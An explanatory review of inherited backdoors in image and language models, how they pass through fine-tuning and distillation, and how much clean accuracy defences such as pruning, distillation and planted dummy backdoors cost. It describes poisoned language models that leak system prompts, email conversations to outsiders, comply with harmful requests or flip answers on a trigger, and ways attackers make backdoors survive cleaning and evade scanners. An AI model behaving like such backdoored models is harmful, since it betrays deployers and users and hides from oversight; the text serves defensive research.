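# The accuracy cost of defences against inherited backdoors, and who should decide how much to pay

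## Inherited backdoors and the two numbers that score a defence

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until the model receives an input with a trigger, which is a particular pattern, word or condition. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects.

Companies and researchers often build new models out of published ones, because training from scratch is expensive. A backdoor in the published model can pass into the new one, where it is called an inherited backdoor. Many of the methods for removing it also make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, so somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

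### A stop sign with a sticker

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the example that most later work starts from. They trained a US street-sign classifier to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the sign had a particular sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. On signs without the sticker, accuracy fell by less than 1%. A self-driving car using this classifier might drive through a junction where it should have stopped.

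Gu and his co-authors imagined a buyer who does not fully trust the supplier and tests the delivered model on images the supplier has never seen. The backdoored classifier passes because none of the buyer's images shows a stop sign with the sticker that triggers the backdoor.

Language models can have the same kind of backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small example in which a model answers questions such as what the capital of Peru is. The model answers correctly even if the user suggests the wrong city. But if a certain odd phrase comes before the question, the model agrees with whatever city the user suggested.

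The trigger can be the length of the input rather than a word or a mark. In *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), a language model misbehaved when its input exceeded a certain number of tokens (the word fragments that the model reads), even though every sentence in the input was harmless.

### Inheritance through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of new examples to suit it to a new task. The new model starts with the old model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and fine-tuning changes them only to a limited extent. If the trigger never occurs in the new examples, none of them train the model to respond to it differently, so the backdoor may remain largely intact.

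Gu and his co-authors tested this by retraining their US classifier to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained model did 25% worse on average when the sticker was present. The retraining data included no Swedish signs with stickers, so the weakness must have come from the original classifier.

In later experiments, inheritance has ranged from almost none to almost complete. At the low end, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on clean data cut a simple backdoor's attack success rate to zero in one small language model and to below 5% in another. The same researchers also optimised backdoors to last, and those survived.

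Wen and colleagues got an intermediate result. They gave a language model a backdoor that made it reveal its system prompt, the confidential instructions a company places before every conversation. Then they fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, against 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean original, a difference too small for anyone to reject the model over.

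The fine-tuning settings also affect whether a backdoor survives. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) studies models that reason in internal vectors instead of written words. After 25 passes over clean data at either of two low learning rates (the size of each training step), the backdoor still succeeded 99 to 100% of the time. At a higher rate, it succeeded 33%, 69% or 0% of the time, depending on how strongly the training also pulled the weights towards zero. Clean performance stayed at 99 or 100% in all nine runs, but the model had already solved the task almost perfectly before fine-tuning, so the result is a poor guide to how much accuracy fine-tuning would lose on harder tasks.

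A backdoor can survive even the full sequence of training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), one trigger still worked in 92.7% of cases after three clean training stages, while another, planted the same way in a model of the same size, worked in 10.5%. Both figures favour the attacker because the model gets 32 attempts at each case. The backdoor was barely visible before the first of those stages, and backdoors that stay dormant until somebody adapts the model are a separate problem for defenders.

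### Inheritance through distillation

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Its developer gives the teacher a set of inputs, records its outputs, and trains the student to reproduce them. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three forms of distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's finished answers, from the scores the teacher gives to every possible answer, or from the teacher's internal activity.

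Learning from the scores is a very common form, and Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, write down its usual training objective:

loss = (1 − α) · CE + α · τ² · KL

The cross-entropy, CE, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the correct labels, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far they are from the teacher's probabilities. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts relative to the labels. The temperature τ flattens both sets of probabilities so that the student also learns from the unlikely answers. If the teacher rates a picture 90% cat, 8% fox and 2% lorry, for example, the student also learns that the picture is more like a fox than a lorry.

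Unlike a fine-tuned model, a student can be trained without copying any of the teacher's weights. It can then learn the backdoor only from the teacher's outputs on inputs chosen by the student's developer. If the trigger is a rare word that never appears in those inputs, the teacher's outputs contain no backdoored behaviour for the student to copy.

De Muri and colleagues tested whether this holds for language models. They took six backdoored Llama 2 models from earlier research, each of which complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. They distilled each of these teachers into a clean Llama 2 chat model, the student, using a popular set of clean instructions called Alpaca. They then gave 300 harmful requests to both teacher and student.

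| Trigger | Teacher complies, with trigger | Student complies, with trigger | Student complies, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of several tokens | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several tokens together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| A phrase giving the year as 2024 | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| A mention of OpenAI | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| A code word at the end of the request | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

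No student complied more than 6% of the time. The last column matters as much as the one before it, because a student that complies equally often with and without the trigger has not inherited a backdoor. By that test, three of the six backdoors were not inherited, and for the other three the trigger made a difference of at most 3 percentage points. The trigger words were rare or absent in the Alpaca instructions, as we would expect from the explanation above.

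However, none of the six attackers had planned for distillation. De Muri and colleagues then built backdoors whose triggers combine several everyday words. Each word is common in the public datasets that people use for distillation, but the full combination almost never appears. Each word alone shifts the teacher's scores slightly towards the bad behaviour. The shift is too small to show in the teacher's answers, but the student learns it over thousands of examples.

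Attack success in students then reached about 60%, but it depended heavily on whether the attacker had guessed which dataset would be used for distillation. In a student distilled on ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations, the attack succeeded 7.8% of the time when the attacker had prepared only for Alpaca, 37.7% when the attacker had also prepared for ShareGPT, and 59.9% when a third dataset was added.

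Some of the other high figures overstate how much of the backdoor was inherited. One student from the Qwen family complied with 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45.3% without it, so most of what it had learned was a general loss of caution. A second series of tests, in which the trigger made the model answer in French, gives clearer evidence. Students from three pairs of model families answered in French 50 to 69% of the time with the trigger and less than 4% of the time without it.

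The contrast is starker in image models. *INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) reports that after distillation on trusted data, the backdoors known at the time succeeded in only 1.4% of cases, while its own backdoor succeeded in over 98%. This backdoor's trigger was image variance, roughly how much the brightness varies across a picture. Every collection of photographs contains some high-variance pictures, so even a trusted dataset contains the trigger.

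Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) generalised this in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*. They call a backdoor support-persistent if its trigger is a pattern that already recurs in clean data. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, four ordinary backdoors worked 96 to 100% of the time in the teachers but less than 1% of the time in the students. The support-persistent ones still worked 95 to 99% of the time in the students.

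They then kept the same teacher and changed only the pictures used for distillation. A different collection of photographs left attack success at 100%. A 50-class subset of ImageNet left it at 95% or more if the subset included the class the attacker was targeting. Without that class, attack success fell to zero. Leaving out the target class can therefore stop even these backdoors, but the developer would have to know which class the attacker had picked, and the student would never see an example of it.

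These teachers were also slightly less accurate on clean pictures than a teacher without a backdoor, scoring 73.1% and 74.6% against 76.7%. The gap would be a clue to anyone who had a backdoor-free version of the same model, but a developer who downloads a teacher normally doesn't have one. Lee and colleagues worked only with image models, and whether language models can inherit backdoors at such rates from clean text is still an open question.

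A student can also acquire a backdoor that its teacher never had. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Mitra and colleagues (2025) left the teacher clean but tampered with the distillation data, and the student ended up with a backdoor. Because the backdoor was not inherited, checking the teacher would not have helped.

In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so the percentages measure how well an existing backdoor transfers, not how many published models contain one.

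### The two scores

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions of the two numbers that describe a model with a backdoor. Clean accuracy is the probability that the model gives the right answer to an input without the trigger. Attack success rate is the probability that the model does what the attacker wants when the input carries the trigger. Language models do much more than sort inputs into classes, so a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) often replaces clean accuracy for them.

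The accuracy cost of a defence is the clean accuracy before it minus the clean accuracy after it, in percentage points. (Abbasi and colleagues subtract the other way round, so that a loss comes out negative.)

Suppose a defence lowers a model's clean accuracy from 93% to 90% and its attack success rate from 95% to 5%. The accuracy cost is 3 points. On 10,000 ordinary inputs, the model now makes 1,000 mistakes instead of 700, a 43% increase, which sounds worse than a 3-point drop. On 1,000 inputs with the trigger, the attack now succeeds 50 times instead of 950.

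Whether the defence is worth using depends on how often triggers appear and how much damage they do. If a successful attack did no more harm than an ordinary mistake, the defence would be worth using only if more than about 3% of inputs carried the trigger. Real attackers may well need far fewer than that. If one input in 10,000 carries the trigger, a successful attack has to be about 333 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake for the defence to be worth using. An attack that harmful is hard to imagine for a photo album, but easy to imagine for a model that can send email or steer a car.

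Even a model with no backdoor can have an attack success rate above zero. Wen and colleagues report a rate of 25% for one such model. The attacker's target was one of four news topics, and the model chose that topic about a quarter of the time. In that setting, a defence that lowered the rate to 25% would have removed the backdoor completely.

### Why a defender can measure only one of them

A defender can measure clean accuracy with ordinary inputs and their right answers, but to measure attack success she must add the trigger to those inputs, and only the attacker knows the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* says that to find the phrase by testing, "you would have to guess it." A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases, and the defender does not know whether the trigger is two words long, or even whether it consists of words. She would also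 have to recognise the bad behaviour when she saw it.

A developer can measure an inherited model's accuracy but not how often a backdoor in it would succeed, and the accuracy is almost no guide to the success rate. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of benchmarks and the unpoisoned model averaged 58.3%.

Scanning tools can help, but each is built on an assumption about what a backdoor looks like. Wen and colleagues ran one that searches for outputs a model produces unusually easily, and it missed their length-based backdoor. Another tool mixes extra text into each input and checks whether the answers change less than they should. It caught the backdoor only when the extra text happened to push the input past the attacker's length limit. A length-based backdoor is quite easy to test for, as Wen and colleagues point out, but only if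 the defender thinks of length.

Researchers can publish both numbers because they planted the backdoor and hold the trigger. A company cleaning a downloaded model can measure the fall in its own test score from 93% to 90%, but it has to trust that attack success has fallen from 95% to 5%, based on other people's experiments with other triggers. It may also be giving up accuracy to remove a backdoor that was never there.

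### The four parties

Four parties stand between a model's training and the person who relies on it, and they differ in what they know and what they can do about a backdoor.

| Party | What it does | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer | Trains and publishes the original model | The training data, the weights and the training process | Anything, up to the moment of release |
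| Downstream developer | Fine-tunes or distils that model into another | The downloaded weights, or at least the model's outputs; its own data; rarely the original training data | The choice of original model, the new training data, and which defence to apply and how hard |
| Deployer | Puts the finished model to use in a product or service | The model's behaviour on the deployer's own tasks, and the inputs that arrive | Which model to buy, what the model may do, and which actions need a person's approval |
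| End user | Works with the deployed system | The answers | What to type, and whether to go on using the system |

The upstream developer can see the most, but may be the attacker. Gu and his co-authors assume a malicious trainer, while Wen and colleagues assume an honest one who has taken in poisoned data from a supplier and is the first victim. Which assumption holds affects how much anyone downstream can rely on the developer to clean the model.

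Wang and Zhao observe that public repositories often lack the resources to test the behaviour of the many models uploaded to them, and that the people who download these models may be unable to test them either. A model file can pass a repository's security scan and still have a backdoor in its weights.

The end user has the least power but can still be harmed. In one test by Wen and colleagues, a backdoor made the model try to email the conversation to an outsider when the conversation grew long enough. The simulated user did nothing unusual to trigger it. Once a conversation had reached 700 tokens, about one page of text, the model produced the email command 78% of the time. Whether the email is then sent depends on the deployer, who can require a person to approve such commands.

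One organisation may fill several of these roles. A company that fine-tunes a model and runs it in its own product is both downstream developer and deployer, so it bears both the loss of accuracy and much of the risk. Where the roles are separate, a downstream developer may choose a defence that lowers accuracy for deployers and end users who never hear about it.

The word "user" is ambiguous in arguments over who should settle the trade-off. It can mean the deployer, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic model, or the end user, such as the doctor who reads the result. The hospital can test the model before it signs a contract, but the doctor usually cannot. In the backdoor papers by Gu et al. and De Muri et al., the "user" is often the downstream developer who adapts the model.

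## The view that backdoors can be removed at almost no cost

A backdoor is hard to find because it stays inactive on ordinary inputs, but this may also make it possible to remove the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. The model's answers to ordinary inputs reflect only its useful behaviour, so a defender can train on these inputs to reinforce that behaviour without reinforcing the backdoor. Neural networks tend to lose abilities that further training does not exercise, so the backdoor should fade while clean accuracy stays about the same.

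The claim that backdoors fade during fine-tuning is doubtful, since several of the fine-tuned models in the previous section kept theirs. Researchers who think backdoors can be removed with almost no loss of accuracy have therefore looked for ways to make models forget them faster.

### Fine-tuning in larger steps

The simplest defence is to fine-tune the suspect model on clean data, minimising the usual training loss:

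loss = CE(model's output for x, correct label of x), averaged over the clean examples x

Sha, He and colleagues (2022) argued in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* that fine-tuning an image classifier is enough if the learning rate is right. In their easiest test, the backdoor was in an encoder, a network that turns pictures into numerical summaries for a classifier to use. When they froze the encoder and trained only a new classifier on top of it, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. Fine-tuning the whole network for one pass over the data cut this to 12.7%. Many developers fine-tune the whole network anyway because it gives better results, so they give up nothing extra for the defence.

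The next test was closer to the usual way of inheriting a backdoor. It used a classifier trained on 100 kinds of object and then fine-tuned to recognise ten different kinds. After 100 passes of fine-tuning at a normal learning rate, a BadNets backdoor still worked 22.1% of the time, down from 94.5%.

Backdoors were hardest to remove from a model that somebody downloads and uses for its original task. One backdoor, whose trigger is a faint pattern blended into the whole picture, still worked 97.8% of the time after 100 passes of ordinary fine-tuning. A learning rate of 0.1 removed backdoors within one pass but lowered accuracy, while low learning rates preserved accuracy but left the backdoor in place.

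Sha and colleagues combined high and low learning rates in a schedule they call super-fine-tuning. The learning rate repeatedly climbs from 0.0003 to 0.1 and falls back for about ten passes, then moves between 0.0003 and 0.001. The high rates disrupt the backdoor, and the low rates repair the damage to ordinary performance. The blended backdoor's success fell from 99.7% to 8.2% in about five minutes on one graphics processor, and the model scored 93.7% on clean pictures. Sha and colleagues report that in most cases accuracy did not drop even after the first pass.

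For these results the defender had a clean copy of the entire training set. A fifth of it was usually enough, but with a tenth the blended backdoor still worked 95.4% of the time. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 removed the backdoor in almost all such cases, but in the blended example it also lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. The loss of accuracy is therefore close to zero only when clean data is plentiful, and a downstream developer rarely has the original training data. Like every other defence in this section, this one also requires the model's weights, so a deployer who only rents access to a model can't use any of them.

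### Distilling the suspect model

Neural attention distillation (NAD), which Yige Li and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds a teacher to the fine-tuning. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean data, which usually weakens the backdoor. This copy becomes the teacher and the original suspect model becomes the student. The student then minimises

loss = CE + β · (difference between the teacher's and the student's attention maps)

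An attention map shows which parts of a picture activate a layer of the network most strongly, and β sets how much weight training gives to matching the maps. Matching them corrects the inner layers directly, whereas ordinary fine-tuning adjusts those layers only through errors in the final answer.

NAD needs labelled pictures. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, removed that requirement by using the suspect model itself as the teacher. Their student only has to match the teacher's probabilities on clean pictures:

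loss = KL(teacher's probabilities, student's probabilities)

This is the distillation loss from the previous section with the labels left out.

The student starts as a copy of the teacher with some of its weights reset to random values. The share of reset weights rises from 1% in the earliest layers to 27% in the deepest blocks, because the early layers detect simple features that are hard to relearn. When Pang and colleagues reversed the order and reset mostly early weights, clean accuracy was 86.3% instead of 91.6%.

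They compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB, a set of German road signs. They trained 14 backdoored models for each of six attacks. The defender had 2,500 clean pictures, except in the last row of the table. The figures are averages over the six attacks.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | GTSRB clean accuracy | GTSRB attack success |
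|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.0% | 21.3% | 99.8% | 54.9% |
| NAD | 91.8% | 11.3% | 99.8% | 31.8% |
| Distillation without labels | 91.6% | 3.7% | 97.1% | 0.5% |
| Distillation without labels, 5,000 pictures | 92.1% | 4.9% | 98.2% | 1.3% |

On CIFAR-10, distillation without labels lowered accuracy by 1.15 points, adding about 115 mistakes per 10,000 pictures to the 726 the model already made. Doubling the number of pictures reduced the loss to 0.63 points. The accuracy gains on road signs are less impressive than they look, because the defender's pictures came from the same test collection as the pictures used to measure accuracy.

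The averages for NAD hide some complete failures. Against one attack on road signs, whose trigger is a wave pattern across the picture, attack success was 96.6% after both fine-tuning and NAD. This makes sense because NAD's teacher is a fine-tuned copy, and if the teacher still has the backdoor, it can do little to remove it from the student. Distillation without labels reduced the same attack's success to 1.6%, probably because the random reset breaks the backdoor before training begins.

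Pang and colleagues also tried cleaning the CIFAR-10 models with pictures of other things. With 2,500 varied photographs from another collection, average accuracy was 91.1%, but the blended backdoor still worked 61.8% of the time. With road signs, accuracy fell to 82.6%, a loss of about 10 points. It seems that a defender doesn't need labelled pictures, but the results depend on which pictures she uses.

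### Penalising the backdoor

The methods described so far rely on the backdoor fading on its own. *BeDKD* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a method for text classifiers, instead trains the model against the backdoor. It begins by finding some poisoned examples in the training data.

To do this, they copy the suspect model and fine-tune the copy on a few clean sentences with deliberately wrong labels. An extra term in the loss keeps the copy's outputs and internal activity close to the original's. The copy can no longer classify ordinary sentences but still responds to the trigger. They then run both models on the training data. The models disagree on clean sentences but still agree on poisoned ones, so a sentence on which they closely agree is probably poisoned.

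Next they train a student, which starts as another copy of the suspect model, with two alternating losses:

trust loss, on clean sentences = λ · CE + (1 − λ) · (difference from the teacher)

punish loss, on suspected poisoned sentences = −[λ · CE + (1 − λ) · (difference from the teacher)]

The suspect model is the teacher in both losses. The trust loss draws the student towards the teacher's behaviour on clean sentences. The minus sign in the punish loss pushes the student away from the teacher and from the label the attacker wanted. Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.3 and found that 320 clean sentences per class and 32 suspected poisoned ones worked best. Because 32 are enough, the search can miss many poisoned sentences. In one test it missed half of the sentences whose trigger was a writing style, but it wrongly flagged only about 1% of clean sentences.

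Wu and colleagues tested six attacks on each of three datasets (SST2 film reviews, OLID offensive posts and AGNews news topics). They also applied the defence to a model trained in the same way on clean data. Their accuracy averages include this clean model, but the averages below cover only the six poisoned models.

| Dataset | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after | Never-poisoned twin's accuracy, before and after |
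|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 96.0% → 1.8% | 90.0% → 90.5% | 92.0% → 91.1% |
| OLID | 97.8% → 1.3% | 80.2% → 82.1% | 82.8% → 81.4% |
| AGNews | 99.2% → 0.8% | 93.6% → 93.6% | 94.0% → 92.9% |

By these averages, removal does not reduce accuracy and sometimes improves it. The averages include one attack, of the six, that had itself badly damaged accuracy, leaving the film-review model at 83.1%, and the defence repaired that damage. Without that attack, the defence lowers accuracy on film reviews by an average of 0.8 points. The never-poisoned twins lost between 0.9 and 1.4 points. A developer who cleans a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor should expect to lose about that much accuracy if it has none.

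The penalty accounts for most of the reduction in attack success. When Wu and colleagues used plain distillation on the film-review models, attack success stayed at 92.9% on average. Pang and colleagues got far better results with a similar loss on images. One likely reason is their random reset, since a student that starts as an exact copy of a backdoored teacher already matches it, so training changes it little.

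BeDKD assumes that the defender has the poisoned training data. This suits a company that trained a classifier on a dataset from the internet, but not a developer who downloaded a model that already has a backdoor. The clean sentences are easier to find. The offensive-posts models had an average accuracy of 82.1% before the defence. This fell to 81.7% when the clean sentences came from a different hate-speech dataset, and by 2.7 points to 79.4% when GPT-4o wrote them.

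### Planting a second backdoor

Large language models are harder to clean with these methods. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) put backdoors into three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tried several defences. Ordinary fine-tuning left average attack success at 41% in Mistral and about 90% in Llama and Qwen. NAD left it at 60% in Mistral, 55% in Llama and 89% in Qwen. These failures did not show up in accuracy. The fine-tuned Llama models scored 95.7% on clean film reviews, slightly more than before, although the backdoor was almost untouched.

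In the Locphylax method, the defender plants two backdoors of her own, with triggers she has chosen, and then removes them. If the unknown backdoor has become entangled with the planted ones, it disappears too.

In one example, the attacker's trigger was a statement that the year is 2024, which made the model begin its answer with "Aha". After the defender planted two other triggers that made the model reply "What can I say", the attacker's trigger produced a pattern of activity in the model's last layer very similar to that of the planted triggers. Lin and colleagues explain this as overwriting, in which the new response also replaces the attacker's response.

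The planting stage minimises

loss = CE on clean examples + CE on examples with each planted trigger + α · clustering loss

The clustering loss pulls the last-layer activity for the two planted triggers together, which helps the overwriting reach the unknown backdoor. The weight α brings the clustering loss to the same order of magnitude as the rest. The recovery stage then minimises

loss = CE on clean examples + CE on examples with a planted trigger and the correct answer

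Across nine combinations of model and trigger, attack success fell from 88–100% to 0–9%. Average clean accuracy rose slightly in all three models, for example from 94.3% to 94.4% in Qwen. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the cleaned models averaged 63.7%, about half a point more than the backdoored ones. Lin and colleagues assume the defender has some clean training data but knows nothing about the trigger or the attacker's aim.

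Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, use a simpler form of the same idea. They fine-tune the model first to obey a dummy trigger, then to answer properly when that trigger appears. Both stages minimise the ordinary loss for predicting the desired answer, with no clustering loss. To see why this might work, they measured how much each trigger changes the model's internal activity, and in which direction. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type changed it in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means an identical direction). Triggers of different types had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, provided both backdoors had the same purpose.

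The attack was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, and it counted as successful if the model did not refuse. To measure utility, GPT-4o graded the model's answers to MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions, from 0 to 10. The table shows averages over three kinds of trigger for a defender who receives a finished model.

| Model | Attack success, before and after | Utility score, before and after |
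|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.9% → 3.4% | 5.18 → 5.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.5% → 1.7% | 5.14 → 5.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.1% → 0.3% | 4.60 → 4.08 |

Iwahana and colleagues see no substantial loss of utility in these results. That is fair for Llama and Qwen, but Mistral lost about half a point, or 11% of its score, and the loss appeared with all three triggers. Mistral's score also fell by 0.6 to 0.7 points when they tested a backdoor that made it insult the user. A developer would want to know in advance which models will lose utility as Mistral did, and these experiments don't explain why it differed from the other two.

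The larger limitation is that the defender must know what the attacker wants. Iwahana and colleagues found that planting and removing a dummy backdoor that produced insults did not reliably remove one that produced harmful compliance. This is hard to reconcile with Locphylax, where a harmless planted phrase was enough to remove backdoors with different effects, including harmful compliance. The clustering loss may explain the difference, but Iwahana and colleagues did not include Locphylax in their comparison.

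Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, looked more closely at which removals carry over to other backdoors. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six language models. Of the eight backdoors, two switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two controlled capital letters, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on text that contained the backdoor's trigger but continued as the original text did.

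In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the capital-letter backdoors also suppressed the French one. The fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after the removal of any other type. Training on clean text alone for the same number of steps weakened none of the eight backdoors, which counts against the simplest version of the argument that backdoors can be removed with almost no loss of accuracy, at least for such short training.

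Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor suppressed another only when it shifted the activity of the model's components in nearly the same way as removing the other backdoor directly would have. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between the distance separating these two patterns of shifts and the other backdoor's remaining attack success averaged 0.93.

Bouger and colleagues report that removal did not harm the models' general performance on three standard tests, MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. But all eight triggers had the same form, three unusual words in a row. They acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore that form, so removal could work less well against a different kind of trigger.

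### Attackers who plan for removal

Almost all of these results come from tests in which the attacker did nothing to resist the defence. Some attackers would try to resist it, and researchers have successfully optimised backdoors to survive fine-tuning, as the previous section described.

An attacker could try to defeat the planted-backdoor methods by building a backdoor whose effect on the model's internal activity is unlike that of any likely dummy. Iwahana and colleagues note this possibility but did not test adaptive attacks. Bouger and colleagues raise it too, and their fixed-sentence backdoors already resist removal even though they were not designed to.

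Lin and colleagues tested Locphylax against one adapted attack. They trained backdoored models to refuse first and then give the harmful answer, to check whether the defence worked only on the first few words. Locphylax still cut attack success to zero in both models they tested. However, they used only 26 adapted examples, and the attack did not target the clustering that Locphylax depends on. None of these attack success rates shows whether a backdoor would return after later training.

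An attacker can also violate the argument's assumption that clean data does not set off the backdoor. The support-persistent backdoors of Lee and colleagues do this by using triggers that already occur in ordinary photographs. Pang and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. Three attacks with faint triggers succeeded more often as they cleaned their models with more unrelated photographs, possibly because some of the photographs contained similar noise. Collecting more clean data may not help against this kind of backdoor, because some of it trains the student to respond to the trigger.

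## The view that removal must be paid for in accuracy

Most of the defences described so far that removed a backdoor with little loss of accuracy relied on data or knowledge that a downstream developer may not have, such as plenty of the original training data, the poisoned examples, or the attacker's aim. The opposing view is that a developer without these has to give up some accuracy, because the weights that carry the backdoor also contribute to the model's normal task.

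Suppose a road-sign classifier has a neuron that responds to small yellow squares. The neuron helps the model recognise signs with yellow parts, but an attacker has also trained the model to use it to detect a yellow Post-it note, the backdoor's trigger. Removing the neuron weakens the backdoor but makes some ordinary signs harder to recognise. A defender who knew the trigger could instead train the model on correctly labelled stop signs with Post-it notes. If she doesn't know it, she can't tell which of the model's thousands of neurons the backdoor uses, so she has to change many of them and accept lower accuracy.

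Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, write down the loss that a defender would ideally minimise:

ideal loss = CE(clean inputs, correct labels) − CE(inputs with the trigger, attacker's label)

The first term keeps the model accurate, and the second drives it away from the attacker's answer. A defender can't compute the second term, so each method below replaces it with a guess about what a backdoor looks like. The guess also matches some useful behaviour, and each method has a setting that determines how much.

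### Removing suspect neurons

Fine-pruning removes the neurons that stay almost inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the rest of the network. It is based on the assumption that the backdoor sits in those nearly inactive neurons. The defender chooses what share of neurons to remove (in image networks, usually whole channels).

Kang Liu developed the method with Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, who had also worked on BadNets. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports that it completely stopped most attacks that aimed at one particular wrong answer. In a road-sign attack where any wrong answer counted as a success, it cut the success rate from 99% to 29%. They also tested an attacker who expects pruning and keeps the backdoor out of idle neurons. The defence cut that attack's success rate from 90% to 37%, and fine-tuning alone worked equally well. Pruning busy neurons to remove a backdoor also removes neurons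 that the network needs for ordinary inputs.

In 2021, Dongxian Wu and Yisen Wang proposed a different test for suspect neurons, called adversarial neuron pruning (ANP). It changes the neurons' weights in the way that most harms performance on clean data, and scores each neuron from 0 to 1 on how well it withstands the change. The defender removes the neurons that score below a threshold, so a higher threshold removes more of the network.

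In the supplement to *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei and colleagues say they raised the threshold from the originally suggested 0.2 to 0.4 because the results were better. They could compare them because they had the triggers, which a developer with a downloaded model doesn't have.

### Training against an invented trigger

I-BAU, a method by Yi Zeng and colleagues, leaves the neurons in place and searches for a substitute trigger. Its objective has two levels:

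minimise over the weights [ maximise over δ: average CE(model's output for x + δ, correct label of x) ]

δ is a single pattern, limited in size, that the defender adds to every clean picture. The inner search finds the pattern that causes the most mistakes, and the outer step trains the model to answer correctly despite it. A larger size limit covers more possible triggers, but the model also learns to ignore more kinds of pattern, probably including some it needs.

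### Moving away from the suspect model

Wei and colleagues' own method, D3, grew out of an experiment with fine-tuning. They took a backdoored model and its fine-tuned version, moved the weights in a straight line from one to the other, and then continued beyond the fine-tuned version. Up to that version, clean performance improved but most of the backdoors still worked. A little further on, attack success fell sharply while the loss on clean pictures hardly changed. They therefore made distance the goal:

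maximise d(θ, θ₀) subject to L(θ) ≤ ε

θ₀ stands for the suspect model's weights, θ for the new weights, d for the distance between them, and L for the average loss on clean data. The limit ε states the trade-off openly, as the amount of clean loss the defender will tolerate in exchange for distance. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 90%, and a loss of 0.5 to about 61%.

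Because a strict limit is hard to enforce during training, D3 actually minimises

−d(θ, θ₀) + λ · max(0, L(θ) − ε)

where λ sets the penalty for exceeding the limit. D3 measures distance only in the network's final layer, because a model that moved all its weights would overfit the few clean pictures available. It also keeps the overall size of those weights fixed. Otherwise training could simply multiply them all by the same number, which adds distance without changing the model's answers.

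λ affected the loss of clean accuracy more than ε did. The table shows averages over three attacks on CIFAR-10, with ε at 0.1. Without a defence, the models averaged 92.0% clean accuracy and 94.9% attack success.

| λ | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 92.5% | 9.4% |
| 30 | 92.4% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 92.4% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 0.2% |

Lowering λ from 40 to 10 reduced accuracy by 0.4 points and attack success by 9 points. Lowering it further to 1 reduced accuracy by another 2.1 points and added almost no security. The best balance is near 10, but finding it requires knowing the attack success rates. Raising ε from 0 to 0.5 changed average accuracy by only 0.4 points.

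Wei and colleagues also explain why distance should work. The attacker trained the suspect model to respond to the trigger, so they assume that its weights sit at a minimum of the backdoor loss, the loss on inputs with the trigger and the attacker's label. For a small move v away from that minimum,

change in backdoor loss ≈ ½ · vᵀHv

where H, the Hessian matrix, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. At a minimum this change can't be negative, and doubling the distance quadruples it.

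However, the attacker also trained the model to do well on clean inputs, so much the same approximation applies to the clean loss, with a different H. Moving the weights in an arbitrary direction could damage both the backdoor and the model's performance on clean inputs. Removal reduces accuracy only slightly if there are directions in which the backdoor loss rises steeply while the clean loss stays nearly flat, and if the defender has enough clean data to find them. The main disagreement with researchers who think removal barely reduces accuracy is over whether these two conditions hold.

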